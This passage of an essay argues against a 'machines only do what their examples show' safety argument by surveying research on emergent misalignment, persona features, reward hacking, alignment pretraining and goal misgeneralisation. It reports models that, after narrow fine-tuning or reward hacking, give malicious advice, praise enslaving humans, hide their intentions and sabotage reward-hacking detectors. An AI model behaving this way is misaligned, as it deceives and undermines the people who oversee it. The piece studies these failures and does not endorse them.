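2. To be a serious danger, a machine would need either superhuman intelligence or demonstrations of harmful behaviour to learn from.
3. Its examples contain neither.
4. So it will not become a serious danger.

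The original argument is about intelligence, so it offers some support for the first line but none for the second. Someone could accept that no machine will ever acquire general intelligence and still worry about what less intelligent machines will do.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith rely on the first half of line 2. They base their case on the complexity of the brain rather than on a lack of examples, but they draw the same comfort from it. They argue that a runaway process in which machines build ever more intelligent machines would require AGI, and that AGI is impossible, so they tell readers to "relax." Even if they are right, this excludes only one route to disaster. A program doesn't have to match people at everything to break into computers, and thousands of copies can try at once. Landgrebe and Smith themselves quote the philosopher Shannon Vallor,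 who is more concerned about software that isn't "smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc" on human institutions.

Tayyar Madabushi's position has narrowed since 2024. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi argue that a language model extrapolates from its training data, and that the prompt selects the relevant part of that data. They reject the idea that models only parrot. For example, models that had just been told that "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity could interpret the phrase in new sentences. The October 2026 version limits its claims to models that only process text. It excludes agents and systems that use tools, which could do the most damage without a person carrying out each step.

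The second half of line 2, that a machine needs demonstrations of harm, is easier to test. Researchers can train a model on data that show no harm of a certain kind and see whether that harm appears anyway.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported such a case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of data. It consisted of 6,000 requests for programming help, each with a reply whose code contained a security flaw that the reply didn't mention. None of the data was about politics, personal advice or the future of AI. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. They called this emergent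 misalignment, where "misaligned" describes a model that acts against the intentions of the people who built it.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise in the controls, which used either secure code or insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. So flawed code alone was not enough, and it mattered whether the code looked like something a careless or malicious assistant would write.

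Other researchers have repeated the result with different data. For the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same subjects had no such effect.

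Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four smaller models on subtly harmful answers. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and another AI model graded the replies. The table gives the share of misaligned replies:

| Model | Harmful medical data | Harmful legal data | Harmful security data | Good data (highest of the three) |
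|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0% |

Most replies were still harmless, and critics have called this kind of test unrealistic and sensitive to where researchers set the cut-offs. But the difference in results between the two kinds of training data is too large and consistent for the choice of cut-off to explain.

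### Why a narrow fault spreads

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

Their own explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens whichever characters would give such answers, and the characters' other habits come with them. A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant it is imitating is malicious. A malicious assistant writes flawed code 90% of the time and a competent one 10% of the time, so each flawed reply multiplies the odds by nine. After four replies the odds are

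(1/999) × 9⁴ ≈ 6.6

or a probability of about 87%. If the user has asked for flawed code to use in a lesson, a competent assistant will write it just as often as a malicious one, and the odds do not move. Training does not literally carry out this calculation, but the calculation fits both the original result and the control.

Wang and colleagues also looked for such characters inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, and found one that responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made their harmful answers less common.

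They then dropped the written demonstrations and trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model received only a score for each attempt, but it still became misaligned on other subjects. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A score carries so little information that the misaligned behaviour must have been easy for training to bring out.

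### From cheating to sabotage

Nobody would deliberately train a commercial product on bad advice, but reinforcement learning can accidentally reward misconduct when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Engineers call this reward hacking. The agents that exploited a bug in their proof checker were reward hacking.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. One cheat was to make a program stop early with a success signal, so that it appeared to pass its tests. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*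 reports that the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. When asked to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that software about 12% of the time.

This experiment shows that misconduct can spread from cheating to sabotage without training on sabotage. It doesn't show that a model will discover cheating on its own, because this model had read hints about it.

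The spread isn't always this wide. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but none of the broad malice that bad advice had produced. But *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, and then produced fantasies about establishing a dictatorship.

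The Anthropic team also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the misconduct from spreading, while strict instructions not to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely. A model probably learns to be disobedient when it cheats against orders, but not when it cheats with permission. Giving the model this permission is called inoculation prompting, and according to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, it can also prevent emergent misalignment.

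### Whether the models had examples after all

A sceptic can reasonably reply that the pretraining data are full of villains, even if the fine-tuning data contained none. People have written about murderers, fraudsters and tyrants for thousands of years, and about rogue AI for about a century. On this view, the models did only what their examples showed, so the first line of the safety argument still holds.

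Much of the evidence supports the reply. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features that caused misalignment in their four models. They found villainous characters, stories of domination, and a lot of sarcasm and mockery. This doesn't prove that such pages created the features, and the pages came from a public collection that only resembles the models' undisclosed training data.

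There is more direct evidence about stories of rogue AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained language models from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. The models then faced thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as secretly building a successor loyal to the model's own goals. These are the results for scenarios based on articles, and for a second set based on textbooks:

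| Training text | Misaligned choices (articles) | Misaligned choices (textbooks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI therefore influences how these models act. The models were small, and choosing at random would have scored 50%, so the first row suggests a weak preference for good behaviour more than a settled preference for bad behaviour. Even so, removing the discussion of AI substantially reduced the misaligned choices.

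The effect of examples depends on more than their content. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model on 1,000 human-written pages that strongly activated its most harmful feature, after tidying up the format. Only 4.6% of its replies were misaligned, and 32% were incoherent. They then had another model write questions and answers based on the same pages. After training on these, 10.4% of replies were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. Questions and answers based on random pages led to only 4% misaligned replies. Training on pages about villains therefore had much less effect than training on similar content written as an assistant's answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the role of assistant rather than create a new one. They could not tell whether the format or the AI-written style made the difference.

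Suppose the sceptic is right that every kind of misconduct in these experiments came from pretraining. The principle that a machine does only what its examples show then holds, but it is no longer reassuring, because the examples show almost everything people have done to each other or imagined a machine doing. Line 3 of the safety argument is false, because the engineers who fine-tuned a model on insecure code could not have predicted from that code that the model would praise the enslavement of humanity.

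A defender can still answer that engineers choose the examples, and so can choose better ones. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and that the benefit lasted through later training. Wang and colleagues needed fewer than 200 examples of secure code to undo the misalignment caused by 6,000 examples of insecure code. So Gurevych is partly right that people can control how these models learn.

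But that kind of control takes work and doesn't prevent every problem. The good examples that Tice and colleagues added did not protect their models against emergent misalignment. People also have to notice a fault before they can repair it, and a test can miss it. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, Wang and colleagues found no misaligned answers with their ordinary test, although the "toxic persona" feature had already become more active.

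### The coin at the end of the level

The sceptic's reply does not apply to an earlier group of experiments, because those systems had never read anything. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to play CoinRun, a video game where a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned the only reward, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the network still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it went to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin.

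"Get the coin" and "go to the end" fit the training levels equally well, just as two rules fitted the seven settings of the lamp. The network's inductive bias favoured "go to the end". Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In another of their tests, a network learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A third network was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. It had trained where keys were scarce, and when they were plentiful it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

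None of these networks was given a demonstration of the wrong goal, and the rewards were correct throughout. The behaviour was harmless because these were games, but the same ambiguity arises whenever two goals agree on all the training cases.

More varied examples help. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. But ordinary training has little reason to care about rare cases. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is away from the end in one level out of 1,000. A network that ignores it loses

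10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 points

per level on average, or 0.1% of the possible score, which training may never correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on regret instead, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the system gets. In the rare level, the regret is the full 10 points, so a method that minimises the worst regret cannot overlook it. In experiments such methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the ideal solution. They can also only correct a mistake in a situation that training is able to produce.

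### If machines generalise badly

According to the safety argument, poor generalisation protects us because a machine that can't go beyond its examples can't surprise anyone. But models also learn good behaviour from examples. Companies train them to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests by showing them good answers or rewarding the good answers they give. If machines fail in situations unlike their training examples, their honesty and caution may fail there too.

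How bad this is depends on whether the system keeps its skills. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system which loses its skills in a new situation can cause only accidents due to incompetence, whereas one that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal can use them to do much more harm. Making systems more capable doesn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the effects of its actions and judging how good they are. If its judgment is biased, more accurate predictions will only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

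Even the account that Tayyar Madabushi now defends gives reason for caution. Bonial and colleagues expect a model's performance to vary widely when its training data offer little guidance, and warn that small changes in context can lead it to draw on the wrong part of those data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are inherently predictable. They recommend that a person stay involved in any high-impact decision, especially where errors have serious consequences or someone might manipulate the context.
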